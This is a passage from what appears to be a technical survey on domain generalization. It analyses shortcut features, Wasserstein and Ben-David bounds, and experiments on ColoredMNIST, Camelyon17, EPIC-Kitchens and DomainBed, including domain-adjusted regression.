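Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The invariant cue $x_1$ is normally distributed with mean $y$ and variance 1 in every domain. The shortcut $x_2$ has mean $\beta y$ and variance 1, where $\beta$ varies by domain. The two cues are independent given the label. Two source domains of equal size have $\beta=2$ and $\beta=1$, so the shortcut is at least as informative as the invariant cue in both. The unseen domain has $\beta=-1$, which reverses the shortcut's correlation with the label.

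ERM with squared loss fits $y$ by $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The best weights follow from the averages over the pooled source data:

$$2w_1+1.5w_2=1,\qquad 1.5w_1+3.5w_2=1.5 .$$

The solution is $w_1=0.263$ and $w_2=0.316$, a ratio of 1 to 1.2. We can therefore treat the weighted sum $z=x_1+1.2x_2$ as the network's single feature, with the classifier predicting $+1$ when $z$ is positive. For examples with label $+1$, $z$ has mean $1+1.2\beta$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1+1.2^2}=1.56$ in each domain. The mean is 3.4 in the first source domain, 2.2 in the second and $-0.2$ in the unseen one. The resulting error rates are 1.5% and 8.0% on the source domains (4.7% on average) and 55% on the unseen domain. A classifier that used only the invariant cue would misclassify 15.9% of examples in every domain.

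Within a class, the pooled source features have mean 2.8 and the unseen ones have mean $-0.2$. Both source distributions lie to the right of the unseen one and have the same spread, so the way to turn the pooled source distribution into the unseen one with the least movement is to shift every point left, by 3.0 on average. This average is the class-conditional 1-Wasserstein distance, which is 0 for the invariant cue alone.

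The steps in between come from other weights on the shortcut. The last column is for a different unseen domain, where the shortcut is stronger than in any source, with $\beta=4$.

| Weight on shortcut | Mean source error | Distance to unseen domain | Error if $\beta=-1$ | Error if $\beta=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.4 | 7.2% | 1.0 | 28.9% | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | 5.1% | 2.0 | 43.8% | 0.05% |
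| 1.2 | 4.7% | 3.0 | 55.1% | 0.01% |

As the weight on the shortcut grows, the source error falls and the distance to the unseen domain rises, as Yeom and colleagues describe. When $\beta=-1$, the target error also rises.

The distances in the table also apply to $\beta=4$, since $-1$ and $4$ are both 2.5 away from the source average of 1.5. But at $\beta=4$ the shift moves each class away from the decision boundary, and the model with the largest distance makes about one error in ten thousand. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the features have moved but not in which direction, so the same distance can occur with failure or with near-perfect transfer.

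### What a larger upper limit allows one to conclude

*Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) discusses the Ben-David bound and calls minimizing this upper limit on the target error "a good proxy" for minimizing the error itself. Pushing the limit low enough does force the target error down, but a higher limit allows a higher error without guaranteeing one, as the last column of the table shows.

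The bound may also be too high to be informative. Suppose the loss is 1 for every wrong answer, falls steadily from 1 to 0 as $z$ moves one unit into the correct side, and stays at 0 beyond that. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. With ERM's feature, the distance term alone is 3.0, so Theorem 3.2 gives an upper limit above 3 for a target risk that cannot exceed 1. A loss with a gentler slope would give a smaller distance term, but it would also be a less informative measure of errors.

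A smaller upper limit on how much a model's loss can change between domains does not guarantee a smaller actual change. A model with a limit of 0.5 can change less than one with a limit of 0.2. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that may use the whole image with one that ignores the background, derives a smaller limit for the second, and infers that it generalizes better. The second model may often generalize better, but the two limits cannot establish that it does.

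### The size of the features

Distances in feature space have no natural unit. Multiplying $z$ by 10 and dividing the classifier's weight by 10 leaves every prediction and loss unchanged. The distance grows from 3 to 30, while the Lipschitz constant, which describes how the loss responds to a move in feature space, falls to a tenth of its value. The bound depends on these two quantities only through their product, which stays the same. With the weights that least squares produced, 0.263 and 0.316, the distance would be 0.79 instead of 3.0.

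So an increase in $W_1$ during training means little by itself. Networks can change the size of their features, which changes the distance even if they use the two cues as before. A comparison has to fix the scale, for instance by dividing by the standard deviation within a class. For ERM's feature, that gives $3.0/1.56=1.92$ standard deviations. Yeom and colleagues avoid this problem by normalizing the features before they compute their penalty, but the theorems don't include that step.

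With the scale fixed, we can check whether the distance grows *during* training. Suppose the feature is a weighted sum of the two cues, and its weight vector has length 1 and starts in a random direction. Its distance to the unseen domain is 2.5 times the absolute weight on the shortcut. ERM ends with a shortcut weight of 0.77 and a distance of 1.92. About 44% of random starting directions have a larger shortcut weight than that. From those starting points, training *reduces* the distance, even though the trained feature still has a shortcut weight of 0.77. ERM's distance is certain to be larger only in comparison with the invariant solution.

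### When the sources agree with each other

In the example so far, ERM's feature has within-class means of 3.4 and 2.2 in the two source domains, and a method that compares the sources can detect this distance of 1.2. The next case gives the shortcut the same strength, $\beta=1.5$, in both sources and leaves the unseen domain at $-1$.

The shortcut's average strength is the same as before, but it no longer varies, which makes the shortcut slightly more useful. Least squares weights the cues 1 to 1.5. The source error falls to 3.6%, and the target error rises to 61%. The two sources have the same distribution, so every distance between them is zero for any features a network could compute. But the class-conditional distance to the unseen domain has grown from 3.0 to 3.75.

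Albuquerque and colleagues derived a bound for domain generalization that keeps these quantities apart. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, limit the risk on an unseen domain by the sum of four terms:

- a weighted average of the source risks;
- the largest distance between any two source domains;
- the distance from the unseen domain to the nearest mixture of the sources;
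- the disagreement between the labeling rule of that mixture and the labeling rule of the unseen domain.

Training can directly lower the first two terms, since both involve only source data. With identical sources the second is already zero, and the last two account for the whole failure. Albuquerque and colleagues also prove that if all pairs of sources are within some distance of each other, all mixtures of the sources are too. The lemma helps with an unseen domain that is close to such a mixture, but not with one where $\beta=-1$, since no mixture of sources in which the shortcut points the right way comes near a domain where it is reversed. They conclude that varied sources matter because they make a new domain more likely to fall near a mixture of old ones.

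### When only the labels have moved

A second variation has no marginal mismatch but a large mismatch within each class. The feature is the shortcut alone, with $\beta=1.5$ in the sources and $-1.5$ in the unseen domain. Its marginal distribution is the same in both, with half of the examples clustered around 1.5 and half around $-1.5$. But the cluster labeled $+1$ in the sources is labeled $-1$ in the unseen domain, so the feature's mean within each class moves by 3. A classifier that errs on 6.7% of the source data errs on 93.3% of the unseen data.

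In the Ben-David bound, the distance term is zero here and $\lambda=1$, because every classifier gets wrong on one domain what it gets right on the other, so its two error rates add up to 1. The limit on the target error is then 106.7%, which is useless. The same 2010 paper contains a cruder inequality that replaces $\lambda$ with the average difference between the two domains' labeling rules. That difference is 86.6% here, and adding it to the 6.7% source error gives exactly the target error of 93.3%. Ben-David and colleagues set this term aside because they expect the labeling rules to differ little in practice, but that expectation fails for features that encode a shortcut.

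The labeling rules can differ on features even if they agree on images. People can tell a cow from a camel in a whole photograph from any country, but if they see only the color of the ground, they have to guess, and the best guess depends on where the photograph comes from. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that it is unclear whether anything limits this disagreement in feature space. In the flipped example, only the noise in the shortcut limits it.

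So $\lambda$ depends on the features as well as the task. If the network had kept both cues, the best single classifier for the two domains would have used the invariant one and erred on 15.9% of each, for a $\lambda$ of 0.32. Discarding the invariant cue raised $\lambda$ to 1. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a similar observation from a real network. The lowest joint error was much higher on features learned while making two domains indistinguishable than on those of an ordinary pretrained network.

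Matching domains too closely can also produce the flip. *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two source domains side by side in a plane. In each domain, the points in the half nearer the other domain have label 1. A classifier that predicts 1 for every point between the two centers is almost always right. Moving the domains on top of each other makes their features identical but their labels opposite, so any classifier's error rates on the two domains then add up to 1.

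ColoredMNIST, too, has no marginal mismatch if color is the only feature, with the values 0 and 1. But the share of red among images labeled 1 drops from 85% in the pooled sources to 10% in the unseen domain, a class-conditional distance of 0.75. A classifier that uses only color misclassifies 15% of the source images. Theorem 3.2 limits its error on the unseen domain to $0.15+0.75=0.90$, which is also its actual error. (The Lipschitz condition holds because the two feature values are 1 apart and the error changes by at most 1 between them.) The bound is therefore exact, and the distance term equals the whole loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues give ColoredMNIST as an example of "correlation shift" and PACS as one of "diversity shift", much the same contrast that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz draw.

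Theorem 3.4 also depends on this distinction. If its $W_1$ compared only features, the distance in the flipped example would be zero, and the theorem would imply that the target risk cannot exceed the source risk. That is false, so $W_1$ must also compare labels. One way to repair the statement is to define the distance between two examples as the distance between their features, plus the largest possible loss divided by $L$ if their labels differ. The argument in the proof then works.

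A similar cancellation makes one of Hong and colleagues' bounds fail. They assume that the object in an image relates to the label in the same way in both domains, and that labels and predictions lie between $-1$ and 1. If the average squared label is also the same in both domains, their Lemma 2 bounds the change in mean squared error by four times the change in the average prediction. Take ERM's classifier from the two-cue example, with the invariant cue as the object and the shortcut as the background, and let it output $+1$ or $-1$. This classifier meets all the conditions, and its average prediction is 0 in every domain because errors on one class balance errors on the other. The lemma therefore implies that the mean squared error stays the same, but it rises from 0.19 on the sources to 2.2 on the unseen domain.

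### When the classifier looks elsewhere

Large class-conditional distances can also be harmless. Suppose the features are the invariant cue and a number that records style, such as the darkness of the lines in a drawing. Style is unrelated to the label and has mean 0 in the sources and 10 in the unseen domain, with variance 1 in both. The distance within each class is then 10, more than three times ERM's in the original example, but a classifier that gives style no weight errs on 15.9% of the examples in every domain.

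The bound overstates the risk because it uses a single Lipschitz constant for all directions in feature space. The loss changes with the invariant cue, and the bound allows for it to change just as strongly with style. Measuring distance only along the direction the classifier uses reduces the distance term to zero. The features of sketches and photographs, for example, may lie far apart for reasons unrelated to how the network tells a dog from a horse, so a large gap does not prove that the network has learned a shortcut.

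A feature distance can also miss a shortcut, depending on where it is measured. Suppose the feature extractor passes on both original cues, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and leaves the weighting to the classifier. The class-conditional distance from the pooled sources to the unseen domain is then 2.5, the amount by which the shortcut has moved, whichever weights the classifier uses. With the same features, ERM's classifier errs on 55% of the unseen data and the invariant classifier on 15.9%. As with Grunenwald and colleagues' frozen language model, the difference lies entirely in the last layer, so it would show up only in a distance between the classifier's output scores.

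### The form of the claim that follows

For a single feature $x_1+wx_2$, the example gives a formula. If $\bar\beta$ is the average strength of the shortcut in the sources and $\beta_T$, its strength in the unseen domain, lies outside the range of the source values, then the class-conditional distance is

$$W_1=|w|\,|\bar\beta-\beta_T| .$$

This supports a version of the second link. Of two networks with features of the same scale, the one whose measured features depend more on a shortcut has the larger class-conditional distance to a domain in which the shortcut's relation to the label has changed. The formula is at best a guide for real networks, which have many features that are nonlinear functions of the image. The claim doesn't follow for marginal mismatch, which can stay at zero while the shortcut reverses, or for the change in distance between the start and end of training.

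The third link, from distance to error, depends on the direction in which the shortcut changes. With ERM's weights, the two-cue model does worse than the invariant cue alone only if $\beta_T$ is below about 0.47. At $\beta_T=0.5$, the shortcut has lost two thirds of its average strength and the class-conditional distance is 1.2, but the error is 15.3%, slightly lower than the invariant cue's 15.9%. If the shortcut becomes pure noise, at $\beta_T=0$, the error rises to 26%. The model does worse than guessing only if the shortcut reverses and $\beta_T$ falls below $-0.83$.

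## What has been measured in trained networks

Testing the second link requires a baseline, either the same network before training or a comparable network that relies less on the shortcut. Researchers have made measurements relevant to both comparisons, using substitutes for the 1-Wasserstein distance in Yeom and colleagues' bound. That distance is hard to estimate from a limited sample of vectors with hundreds of dimensions. The results depend partly on which differences each substitute can detect.

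### Splitting the error and the distance

In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) use four error rates to distinguish the ways a network can fail on an unseen domain. To get these rates, they keep the trained feature extractor fixed and vary only the linear classifier on top of it.

| Error | Linear classifier on the features | Tested on |
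|---|---|---|
| $e'_0$ | the trained one | source domains |
| $e'_1$ | the best one for the unseen domains | unseen domains |
| $e'_2$ | the best one for source and unseen domains together | unseen domains |
| $e'_3$ | the trained one | unseen domains |

Finding the classifiers for $e'_1$ and $e'_2$ requires labels from the unseen domains, so these errors serve for diagnosis only. Each error is usually at least as large as the one above it, and the differences split the target error into four parts:

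$$e'_3=e'_0+(e'_1-e'_0)+(e'_2-e'_1)+(e'_3-e'_2).$$

Suppose the four errors are 5%, 9%, 15% and 40%. The first 5 points are *underfitting*, since the network makes these errors even on its source domains. The next 4 points are *inseparability*, because the features do not separate the unseen domain's classes as well as they should. Another 6 points are *misalignment*, which arises when each group of domains has a good classifier of its own but no single classifier suits both. The last 25 points are *classifier non-invariance*, which arises when a classifier that works for all the domains exists but training picks a different one. With one source and one unseen domain, $e'_2$ is the unseen domain's share of the term $\lambda$ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

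For the distance between domains, Galstyan and colleagues train a linear classifier to recognize which domain a feature vector comes from, much as Ben-David and colleagues did with newspaper and biomedical text. The score is the classifier's accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing. With four domains, a classifier that is right 70% of the time scores $0.70-0.25=0.45$, and a score of 0 means that a linear classifier cannot tell the domains apart. They compute the score in three ways:

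- $d'_0$ compares the source domains with one another.
- $d'_1$ compares source and unseen domains, ignoring the labels, so it measures marginal mismatch.
- $d'_2$ makes the same comparison within each class and averages over the classes, so it measures class-conditional mismatch.

Multiplying all features by 10 leaves these scores unchanged, which removes the problem of units. But the scores barely change once domains are well separated. If two normally distributed clusters lie six standard deviations apart, a linear classifier assigns 99.9% of points to the right cluster. Doubling the separation then doubles the Wasserstein distance but barely changes the score. The scores also include differences in directions that have no weight in the label classifier.

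Galstyan and colleagues prove that if the features of each class have the same distribution in every domain, a network with no errors on the source domains also makes none on the unseen domains. In this case, every term of Yeom and colleagues' bound is zero. Their framework assumes that each class is equally common in all domains, so their test sets exclude TerraIncognita, which badly violates that assumption.

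### What ordinary training does to the distance

The ColoredMNIST in these experiments has three digits and five domains, unlike the red and green version. Each domain has its own three random colors, one for each digit, where a "color" is a vector of 50 numbers. Color therefore identifies the digit perfectly in every source domain, but an unseen domain has new colors that the network was not trained to connect to a digit.

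Galstyan and colleagues trained small convolutional networks with ERM and with six methods intended to generalize better. All seven methods made the source domains indistinguishable to a linear classifier, but the unseen domain remained easy to recognize. The networks fitted the source data almost perfectly, and their features also separated the three digits in the unseen domain. Even so, their error on the unseen domain was usually above 80% and consisted of misalignment and classifier non-invariance.

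Guessing among three digits would give an error of about 67%, so the networks did worse than chance. This could happen without the shortcut being reversed. In the new domain, a network that used only color would assign the same label to every image of a given digit, so its error would depend on which labels it happened to assign to the three random colors.

A likely reason for the pattern is that the labels constrain only how the network treats the source colors. To classify the source images, the network has to map three different colors of the same digit to points in feature space that the linear classifier treats the same way, but nothing in the loss determines where it maps a fourth color. This merging of source colors resembles *neural collapse*, the tendency of features of the same class to contract toward a single point late in training, though Galstyan and colleagues did not measure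 the contraction.

This result confirms part of what Yeom and colleagues describe. ERM can reach a very low source error with features that leave an unseen domain far from the source domains, and the distances between the source domains do not reveal this. But the result does not establish that training increased the distance to the unseen domain. An untrained network's features also carry information about color, so the unseen domain may have been just as easy to recognize before training. On this reading, training only shrank the distance between the source domains.

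In one experiment, Galstyan and colleagues tracked the error over time after adding a weak penalty, with a weight of 0.1, on the statistical dependence between features and domain. The source error was large at first. As it fell, the three other parts of the target error grew, and the target error stayed above 70% throughout. The four parts must add up to the target error, so if that total barely moves, any fall in the source error must reappear in the other parts, whatever happens to the distance between the features. The pattern therefore does not by itself show that lowering the source error widened the shift.

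When the penalty's weight was close to 1, the network became invariant across all domains, including the unseen one, and its error was 9% on both the source and unseen domains. ERM's source error was close to zero, so giving up color lowered accuracy on the source data. Grunenwald and colleagues saw a similar drop in their text experiments. Galstyan and colleagues also trained networks of six different widths with this penalty. The larger networks fitted the source data better, but the unseen domain was easier to recognize in them, which is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' argument that larger networks are more prone to shortcuts.

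Galstyan and colleagues got a different result with medical images. They used a version of the Camelyon17 dataset that contains 450,000 small patches from images of lymph node tissue, taken from patients at five hospitals. The task is to decide whether a patch contains tumor tissue. Each hospital is a domain, with three used for training and two unseen, and the dataset's designers made tumors equally common in each. Nobody planted a shortcut in the data, but the hospitals differ in ways that a network could exploit.

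On this dataset, a linear classifier could distinguish the domains about equally well with or without an unseen hospital among them. After the first few epochs (passes through the training data), many of the methods made the hospitals harder to tell apart, including ERM, which has no penalty on the distance between them. So the marginal mismatch shrank during ordinary training rather than paradoxically increasing.

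Transfer did not improve as the distance between the hospitals' features shrank. While the hospitals were easy to distinguish, inseparability was fairly stable, and classifier non-invariance was the largest part of the error on one of the unseen hospitals. Once the distance had become small, inseparability swung widely between epochs and between runs that differed only in their random seed. Inseparability was the largest part of the error for the networks that did well overall. The features of different hospitals had moved together, but they no longer reliably separated tumor from healthy tissue in the unseen hospitals. Ben-David and colleagues' random combinations of word features failed in a similar way. Galstyan and colleagues say that the causal link between invariance and poor features is not clear.

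The scores that Galstyan and colleagues discuss for Camelyon17 ignore the labels, so they do not refute the claim about *class-conditional* mismatch. Such a score can be small even when tumor patches from one hospital overlap in feature space with healthy patches from another. Galstyan and colleagues' theorem implies that some mismatch within classes must remain whenever a network with no source errors makes errors on an unseen hospital. Whether that mismatch grew or shrank during training has to be measured separately.

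### Networks with an additional cue to exploit

*MER-DG* (Yarici and AlRegib, 2026) compared networks on EPIC-Kitchens, a set of recordings of actions such as cutting and pouring. Its data cover eight actions in three kitchens, and each kitchen is a domain.

Yarici and AlRegib trained a video network and an audio network separately, then trained the same two feature extractors together with a classifier that received both sets of features. They argue that the joint network can use the way sound and picture go together in a particular place, a cue that neither network has on its own. For example, in a quiet home kitchen, the sound of chopping coincides with the visible movement of the knife. That relation no longer holds in a noisy commercial kitchen, although the look of the movement and the rhythm of the sound would each still be informative. They call the reliance on such relations *fusion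 overfitting*.

The study compared the features of source and unseen kitchens using two similarity measures. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) measures how similar each pair of examples is within each set of features, then compares the two patterns. *Procrustes similarity* measures how well one set fits onto the other after the best rotation. The study computed both within each class and averaged them over the classes. It also trained a linear-style classifier on the whole feature set to predict the kitchen, and estimated the *effective rank*, roughly the number of dimensions the features use.

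| Features | Training | Linear CKA | Procrustes | Kitchen recognized | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | separate | 0.186 | 0.524 | 81.87% | 265.5 |
| Video | joint | 0.147 | 0.422 | 82.69% | 235.9 |
| Video | joint, with entropy penalty | 0.191 | 0.551 | 79.58% | 290.0 |
| Audio | separate | 0.263 | 0.584 | 65.41% | 163.6 |
| Audio | joint | 0.187 | 0.503 | 67.14% | 144.1 |
| Audio | joint, with entropy penalty | 0.287 | 0.616 | 62.59% | 204.2 |

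Joint training lowered the similarity between source and unseen kitchens by 14% to 29%, including results from a nonlinear version of CKA. This is the most direct evidence here that training with an additional shortcut leaves same-class features further apart. The kitchen classifier's accuracy changed much less, rising by 0.8 points for video and 1.7 for audio from levels already far above the one third that guessing would give with equal numbers of clips. Features from separate training carried almost as much information about the kitchen as those from joint training.

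Both ways of training use ERM, so the comparison isolates the effect of training two feature extractors together and does not test ERM against a different objective. It also does not show that ERM moves domains further apart than they were before training, because the table has no row for the starting weights, which in both cases were pretrained on large video and sound collections.

Yarici and AlRegib also did not manipulate the supposed shortcut, for example by pairing each video clip with the sound of another clip of the same action, so something else may have reduced the similarity. When each input was tested alone on the *source* kitchens, joint training gave lower accuracy than separate training. Video accuracy was 73.28% rather than 76.45%, and audio accuracy was 52.49% rather than 55.37%. A shortcut specific to the source kitchens should not make features worse there, unless it only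 works when both inputs are present. Fusion overfitting would involve such a shortcut, but ordinary neglect would also lower accuracy. If video already brings the loss close to zero, audio receives little training signal, as in gradient starvation.

The similarity measures also have limitations. CKA subtracts the average from each set of features, so it does not detect a shift that moves a whole class by the same amount, which is the only change within a class in the two-cue example. Procrustes similarity ignores rotations, although rotating the features can ruin a fixed classifier's predictions. Both measures also need paired examples, and clips from different kitchens have no natural pairing.

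If the pairing within a class is arbitrary, the number of dimensions matters as well. Take $n$ pairs of unrelated vectors, each with $p$ independent and equally variable dimensions. The usual estimate of linear CKA is then close to

$$\frac{p}{n+p}$$

instead of 0. With 100 pairs, it is about 0.33 for 50 dimensions and 0.20 for 25. Features that use fewer dimensions will thus look less similar across kitchens even if the kitchens have not moved apart. Joint training reduced the effective rank by 11% to 12%. If effective rank is a fair stand-in for $p$, this effect could explain a drop in CKA of at most that size, so it accounts for some of the change and probably not all of it.

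The rows with an entropy penalty show the remedy that Yarici and AlRegib propose. For each feature extractor, they add one loss term that grows when a feature dimension varies too little and another that grows when dimensions are correlated. Although neither term compares domains, the penalty raised the similarity between source and unseen kitchens slightly above the level of separate training. It also reduced the kitchen classifier's accuracy by 3.1 points for video and 4.5 for audio, relative to joint training without the penalty. Those reductions are harder to attribute to the number of dimensions, because more dimensions should make a kitchen easier to recognize.

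### Whether the distance goes with the error

The third link says that a wider mismatch raises the target risk. The accuracies from the same kitchen experiments allow a check.

| Network | Source kitchens | Unseen kitchen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, trained separately | 76.45% | 59.46% | 17.0 |
| Video, taken from joint training | 73.28% | 56.53% | 16.8 |
| Audio, trained separately | 55.37% | 44.17% | 11.2 |
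| Audio, taken from joint training | 52.49% | 42.32% | 10.2 |
| Video and audio together | 77.21% | 59.09% | 18.1 |
| Together, with entropy penalty | 76.88% | 62.82% | 14.1 |

The jointly trained features lost accuracy in the unseen kitchen, but they lost slightly more in the source kitchens. Their class-conditional similarity fell by up to 29%, and the difference between source and unseen accuracy did not grow for either video or audio. Yarici and AlRegib nevertheless present the lower accuracy in the unseen kitchen as evidence of overfitting to the source kitchens.

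The complete joint network weakly fits the expected pattern. Compared with video alone, it gained 0.8 points in the source kitchens and lost 0.4 in the unseen one. Neither change is large, given that its accuracy on single held-out kitchens varied by about 0.3 points between random seeds. Adding the entropy penalty barely changed source accuracy, but it raised accuracy in the unseen kitchen by 3.7 points and the linear CKA of the combined features from 0.221 to 0.311. Networks with similar source risk are suitable for testing the claim, and of these two, the one with more similar features transferred better. It is unknown whether it relied less on a shortcut or retained more useful features. When Yarici and AlRegib applied the penalty to the separately trained networks, accuracy barely changed, but their similarity results do not cover those networks. If similarity rose there without any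 gain in accuracy, that would indicate that the penalty affects the measure itself.

Galstyan and colleagues compared the distance $d'_1$ with the error on an unseen domain across their trained networks. The two were positively correlated on ColoredMNIST, at 0.4 to 0.5, but not correlated on Camelyon17.

Another experiment on Camelyon17 shows more clearly that a large marginal distance is compatible with good transfer. Galstyan and colleagues took a network pretrained without labels on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, froze its features, and trained only a linear classifier on the hospital data. The hospitals were easy to tell apart in these features, more so than in the features of a network they trained in full with ERM. Yet the linear classifier misclassified only 13.8% of the patches from one unseen hospital and 7.7% from the other, compared with 16.4% and 28.7% for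 the fully trained network. That network started from random weights and had a different architecture, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the larger distance or to freezing alone. Two hospitals are also a small sample, and across training epochs, accuracy on one had essentially no correlation with accuracy on the other.

Yeom and colleagues report a stronger relation on VLCS, where they held out one of the four photo collections at a time. Every 10 training steps, they recorded the alignment loss on the held-out collection and the *generalization gap*, which is the target error minus the average source error. The correlation was 0.694 over all recordings and 0.708 without the first 200 steps. They take this as support for their theorem that the alignment loss limits the feature mismatch.

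The description of the experiment omits the training method. If Yeom and colleagues trained the networks with ERM, the figures describe features learned without a penalty, which is the case at issue. If they used their own method, the figures are weak evidence about ERM. Either way, the correlation does not test the theorem directly, because they did not measure any Wasserstein distance.

The alignment loss is also a poor proxy for that distance. It is low if a held-out image's features lie near the average features of its own class in the source collections and far from the averages of other classes. Computing it requires the image's true label, and a classifier that assigned each image to the class with the nearest average would use the same comparisons. The loss is therefore close to a measure of target error itself, and would likely rise with the gap even if shortcuts played no part.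 In the two-cue example, unseen domains with $\beta=4$ and $\beta=-1$ lie at the same Wasserstein distance from the sources, but the alignment loss for an example at its class mean is about 0.9 in the first and 1.8 in the second.

Pooling the recordings also makes the correlation harder to interpret. Successive recordings from one run resemble each other, and both quantities change during training. The generalization gap can widen just because the source error falls. The four collections also differ greatly in difficulty. In the same paper's benchmark, ERM classifies 97.7% of images correctly when Caltech-101 is held out and 64.3% when LabelMe is held out. Images that are easy to classify will tend to have both a small gap and a low alignment loss. If differences between collections made up 70% of the variance in each quantity and were perfectly correlated, the pooled correlation would be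 0.7 even if the two quantities were unrelated within every run.

For the same reason, the correlation's reported p-value of less than $10^{-67}$ is not meaningful. A p-value that small for a correlation of 0.694 implies at least about 460 recordings, and the calculation treats them all as independent. If most of the correlation comes from differences between collections, the effective number of observations is closer to four. It would be more informative to compute a separate correlation for each held-out collection, across networks from many independent runs at the same stage of training.

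### Varying only the shortcut

Galstyan and colleagues varied the training method and network size, Yarici and AlRegib varied whether two feature extractors learn together, and Yeom and colleagues followed networks through training. None of these experiments varied the strength of a known shortcut while keeping everything else the same. The strong penalty on ColoredMNIST comes closest, because it produced a network that no longer depended on color. But the penalty acts directly on the dependence between features and domain, so a smaller distance afterwards is partly its intended effect and cannot show how much the shortcut had contributed to the distance.

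The red and green version of ColoredMNIST would suit such an experiment. Zheng and Teng's color-swapping runs already include ERM networks that depend on color to different degrees. The missing step is to measure the class-conditional distance in those networks at a fixed scale.

All the networks would need to be compared on the same two sets of images. Strengthening the shortcut in the training data also makes that data differ more from the unseen domain, so the feature distance between each network's own training data and the unseen domain would grow even if the network used color no more than before. If the test sets were fixed, only the network's use of color could change the distance. Measuring the same networks before training would also show whether ERM had increased the distance or only failed to reduce it.

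## Whether the fault lies in the features or the classifier

When a network that has learned a shortcut fails on an unseen domain, its features may lack the invariant cue, or they may contain both cues while the classifier gives the shortcut too much weight. Yeom and colleagues treat the failure as a problem with the features and use a penalty to pull them closer together. The main rival explanation is that ERM already learns features that are good enough for unseen domains and only the last linear layer needs to change, which would leave every feature distance as it was.

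### Fitting the classifier with data from the unseen domain

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, tested the rival explanation on several DomainBed datasets. They started from a pretrained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and compared three procedures:

- *Ordinary training*: ERM trains the whole network on the source domains.
- *New classifier*: ERM trains the whole network on the source domains. The researchers then freeze the features and fit a new linear classifier to labeled data from the source domains and the unseen domain together.
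- *Full access*: ERM trains the whole network on all domains, including the one that is supposed to be unseen.

Rosenfeld and colleagues call using data from the unseen domain "cheating", although they tested each network on images it had not been trained on. Training with full access to that domain's data shows how accurate the network can be when training and test data come from the same domains. If ERM on the source domains had discarded information that the unseen domain requires, the new classifier should be much less accurate than this.

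The new classifier usually came close and sometimes did better, though on a few domains it fell about 5 points short. It gained roughly 10 to 15 points over the best ordinary results, which removed most of the loss from moving to an unseen domain without any change to the features.

The number of features alone does not explain the result. To test whether a linear classifier with so many features could fit almost anything, Rosenfeld and colleagues repeated the procedure with the features of the pretrained network before ERM had trained it on the source domains. These features did not reliably give good accuracy.

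The experiment gives a lower bound on the accuracy that ERM's features allow, because a nonlinear classifier might do better than the linear one used here. Finding the linear classifier took labeled data from the unseen domain, so this is not a usable method for domain generalization. In the two-cue example, if the features are the two original cues and least squares fits the classifier to the two source domains and the unseen domain in equal parts, the error on the unseen domain falls from 55% to 24%. The source data alone would not lead to those weights. Galstyan and colleagues call this part of the error classifier non-invariance.

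The result also doesn't prove that the features contain an *invariant* cue. Some features may respond only to sketches, for example, and a classifier trained on labeled sketches can learn separate weights for them. It can then classify sketches well even if no cue works the same way for sketches and photographs.

### Adjusting each domain separately

Rosenfeld and colleagues then looked for a better classifier that needs only source data. Their method, *domain-adjusted regression*, treats each domain as a distorted version of a shared set of features and tries to undo the distortion:

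1. Train the whole network on the source domains with ERM, then freeze its features.
2. For each source domain $e$, compute the mean $\mu_e$ of the features and their covariance matrix $\Sigma_e$, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.
3. Multiply the domain's features by $\Sigma_e^{-1/2}$. Within each domain, the adjusted features are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
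4. Fit one linear classifier to the adjusted features of all source domains. Require it to give every class the same probability at each domain's mean, so that a domain's average appearance does not affect the prediction.
5. In the unseen domain, whose covariance is unknown, use the average of the source adjustments.

With $k$ classes and a matrix of weights $\beta$, the fourth step solves

$$\min_\beta \sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\big[\ell(\beta^{\top}\Sigma_e^{-1/2}x,\,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{softmax}\big(\beta^{\top}\Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e\big)=\tfrac1k\mathbf{1}\ \text{ for every } e .$$

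Here $x$ is a frozen feature vector, and softmax turns the classifier's scores into probabilities. An alignment penalty would change the feature extractor so that the domains' features match, which can remove useful differences between them. Domain-adjusted regression leaves the extractor unchanged and rescales its output.

Rosenfeld and colleagues compared linear classifiers on the same frozen features. The methods were ERM, IRM and a version of ERM that compensates for domain size so that large domains don't dominate. The table shows each method's accuracy averaged over the held-out domains. Office-Home and DomainNet contain images of objects in four and six visual styles, respectively.

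| Dataset | ERM | ERM, domains reweighted | IRM | Domain-adjusted regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| PACS | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| VLCS | 77.9% | 78.1% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| DomainNet | 40.1% | 41.9% | 42.0% | 42.4% |

The largest gain over ERM is 3.2 points, far less than the 10 to 15 points possible with labels from the unseen domain. On DomainNet, simple reweighting accounts for most of the gain and closely matches IRM, whose accuracy tended to fall as its penalty grew stronger. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM's advantage over ERM here came mainly from the reweighting.

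They also fitted a separate classifier to each domain and measured how similar the classifiers' weights were, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The adjustment raised the average similarity from 0.81 to 0.90 on PACS and from 0.27 to 0.65 on VLCS. Yet accuracy on VLCS did not improve, so making the classifiers more similar was not enough to improve transfer there.

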